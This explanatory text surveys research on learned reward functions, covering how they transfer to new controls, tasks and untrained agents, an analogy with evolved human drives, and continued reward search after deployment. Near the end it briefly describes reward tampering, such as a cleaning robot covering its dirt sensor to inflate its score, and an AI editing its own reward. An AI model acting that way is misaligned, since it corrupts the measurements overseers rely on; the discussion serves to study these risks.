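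The researchers trained the reward network over many lifetimes, each starting with an untrained agent and a randomly drawn task. The goal was to maximize the total task reward over each lifetime. Calculating the meta-gradient through thousands of policy updates was infeasible, so they calculated it through five and trained a second network to estimate the return from the rest of the lifetime. They simulated 64 lifetimes in parallel and adjusted the reward network 200,000 times.

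In one task, the agent moves around a 5×5 room with three objects, and each episode ends when it reaches one of them. The objects' values stay fixed for a lifetime of 50 episodes. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward discouraged agents from visiting B, got them to try A and C, and then encouraged them to return to the better one. A perfect version of this strategy earns about 0.385 per episode on average, compared with 0.25 for always choosing C.

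This strategy depends on the ranges. If A and B swapped ranges and the network still discouraged visits to B, the agent would try A, settle on C and average about 0.24, although trying B and C would still earn 0.385.

In another version, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The network began giving negative rewards a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent's choices more random and helped it adjust. In a room where the values never swapped, the same penalties would presumably drive the agent away from the best object for no benefit.

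Zheng and colleagues tested transfer by changing the agent's controls. They either swapped left with right and up with down, or added four diagonal moves. New agents still learned well from the reward, because it depended on where the agent went and not on which action took it there. The reward also worked for Q-learning agents, although the search for the reward had used a different learning algorithm.

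By contrast, two methods that transfer a learned policy did badly when the controls were reversed. One of them had outperformed the learned reward with the original controls, so transferring a reward traded some performance under familiar conditions for more flexibility.

These transfer results come from the room with three objects, and the objects kept their original ranges of value. They show that a learned reward can still work after a change in controls or learning algorithm, but they don't test a change in what is worth doing. The network also needs the task reward as an input, so somebody has to measure that reward wherever new agents train.

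### New positions and new tasks

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) tests transfer on MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. It treats the reward function as a second reinforcement-learning agent whose actions are the rewards it gives the first. The second agent learns from the first agent's results, so training it doesn't require differentiating through the first agent's learning.

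The researchers first ran a separate search for each of three tasks: reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button. Each search used 50 variations of its task, such as different door positions. The researchers then trained new agents on 50 variations that the search had not used. The agents had only 4,000 steps to learn. They succeeded as often on the new variations as on the old ones, and more often than agents trained on MetaWorld's hand-designed dense rewards.

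A harder test used ten kinds of task for the search and five others for evaluation. The search tasks included opening a door and closing a drawer, while the new tasks included closing a door and opening a drawer. The learned reward still improved untrained agents, but their success rate was considerably lower than on the ten original tasks.

The results support reusing a reward when only positions change, at least on these three tasks. They are less informative about new tasks, where Pappalardo and colleagues compared the learned reward only with another learned training signal. It might still be better than a hand-written reward. The researchers also ran only three searches per method.

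Their outer objective was not especially simple either, because during the search it used MetaWorld's dense rewards, which people had designed by hand for each task. After the search, the reward network used only a sparse signal of success, so the designers did not have to write dense rewards for the new tasks.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

A learned reward that worked for one agent may not train another from scratch. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) studied this with rewards learned from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. A formula based on the true reward, rather than human judges, generated the comparisons. The researchers trained one agent while the reward was still being learned, then froze the reward, trained new agents on it and scored them by the true reward.

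In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. They suspect that the comparisons came to show mostly good running, and so contained little information about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

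A smaller experiment had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the true reward was for staying in the inside room. The original agents usually stayed there, so few clips showed the other room, and the learned reward for that room was sometimes far too high. Some new agents had true scores near zero, much worse than the original agents. Averaging the rewards from five networks solved the problem in this environment.

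The comparison is limited because these rewards were learned from preferences rather than found by a reward search. A preference model has to predict which clip a judge will choose, and it is never tested on whether it can train an agent from scratch. A search like Eureka's does test this, because it trains an agent on every candidate reward and compares the results. So does Zheng and colleagues' 2020 method, in which each lifetime starts with an untrained agent.

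Rewards from other searches may be less likely to work for new agents. BARFI and the 2018 method from Zheng and colleagues adjust the reward while one agent learns, so by the end the reward only has to suit an agent that already has some skill. Freezing that reward and training several new agents on it would show whether it also works for untrained agents.

A learned reward can also work for a new agent early in training and fail later. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports that reward networks trained with Q-learning agents could also train agents that used SARSA, a related algorithm. But on two tasks, some versions of the network produced good policies and then made them worse as training continued, which a designer who checked only the early results would miss.

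DiscoRL's learned update rule transferred to new games, the widest transfer reported in 2025. That result doesn't show that a learned reward would transfer as widely.

### Evolved drives

Singh and colleagues present reward search as a model of evolution, with reproductive success as the outer objective and inborn drives as the training reward. They describe eating, sex and childhood play as rewarding because they helped animals reproduce, although none is itself reproductive success. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that making such intermediate activities rewarding has an evolutionary advantage when an animal doesn't fully understand how the world works.

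A taste for sugar is a familiar example of such a drive in a changed environment. When sweet foods were scarce and mostly fruit and honey, the taste led people to useful calories. Now it also leads them to eat far more sugar than is good for them. The drive stayed much the same while the food supply changed, like the worm reward in a world where fishing is worthwhile.

The analogy has several weaknesses. Evolution has no intended goal that someone could misstate, so the sugar example only illustrates training-reward error. It may not be a clear case even of that, since much of the illness linked to sugar comes late in life and may have little effect on how many children people have. A designer can also simulate some changes in the environment before they happen, which evolution can't do.

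People can also overrule their drives. *Reward Function Design*, an essay that treats innate human drives as a reward function, gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with alcoholism change what they find rewarding by taking disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This protects them from a drive that no longer benefits them, but a designer may not want an AI system that edits its own reward, because its later behaviour would be harder to predict.

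The essay's author also says, in a reply to a comment, that designers would probably have to set the strength of such drives by trial and error, in a test environment that would inevitably differ from the real world. An AI system might, for example, learn compassion for other AI systems but be indifferent to people.

### Continuing the search after deployment

If conditions change, the designer could let the reward change too. Sorg's gradient-ascent algorithm adjusts the reward while the agent is running. It needs no extra data from before deployment, and its computation per step is proportional to the agent's own. In his experiments, it produced better agents than training on the designer's reward directly.

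This remedy works only if F, the designer's measure, can still be measured. Sorg assumes that the agent can observe everything F depends on, though he notes that the optimal reward problem doesn't require this. A game provides its score wherever people play it, and a simulator can count broken vases, but a cleaning robot in a home may be unable to count them.

Suppose the search used the corrected objective, dirt removed minus 10 per broken vase, and found a reward that produces careful cleaning (policy B). In the customer's home, the robot can weigh its dust bag but can't detect broken vases. If the search continues there with dirt removed as the only objective, fast cleaning (policy C) scores 10 and careful cleaning scores 8, so the search switches to a reward that produces fast cleaning. Continuing the search to correct training-reward error then brings back the outer-objective error that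 the designer had already fixed.

The search must also evaluate each reward over enough steps. In the Fish-or-Bait estimates, the worm reward still leads after 20,000 steps, at 800 against 590. A search that compared the two then would keep the worm reward even if the agent had 30,000 steps left.

Differences in the rate of rare accidents take even longer to detect. Suppose one reward produces cars that crash once per 100,000 kilometres and another produces cars that crash twice as often. After 1.2 million kilometres with each, we would expect 12 crashes with the first and 24 with the second. That difference is about two standard errors, barely enough to tell the rewards apart, and by then the cars have crashed 36 times. In a simulator, testing a bad reward uses only computing time.

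The agent may also be able to influence the measurement. Metoyer cites research on when an agent has an incentive to tamper with the process that produces its reward. In a deployed search, a robot that covers its dirt sensor raises its own score and also causes the search to keep the reward that led to this behavior.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by collecting measurements from deployed agents but running the search in an updated simulator. They can then test the new reward on fresh agents before releasing it. People still have to notice what has changed and add it to the simulator. Inverse reward design can make a robot act cautiously around features that were missing from training, but only if the robot detects that they are new.
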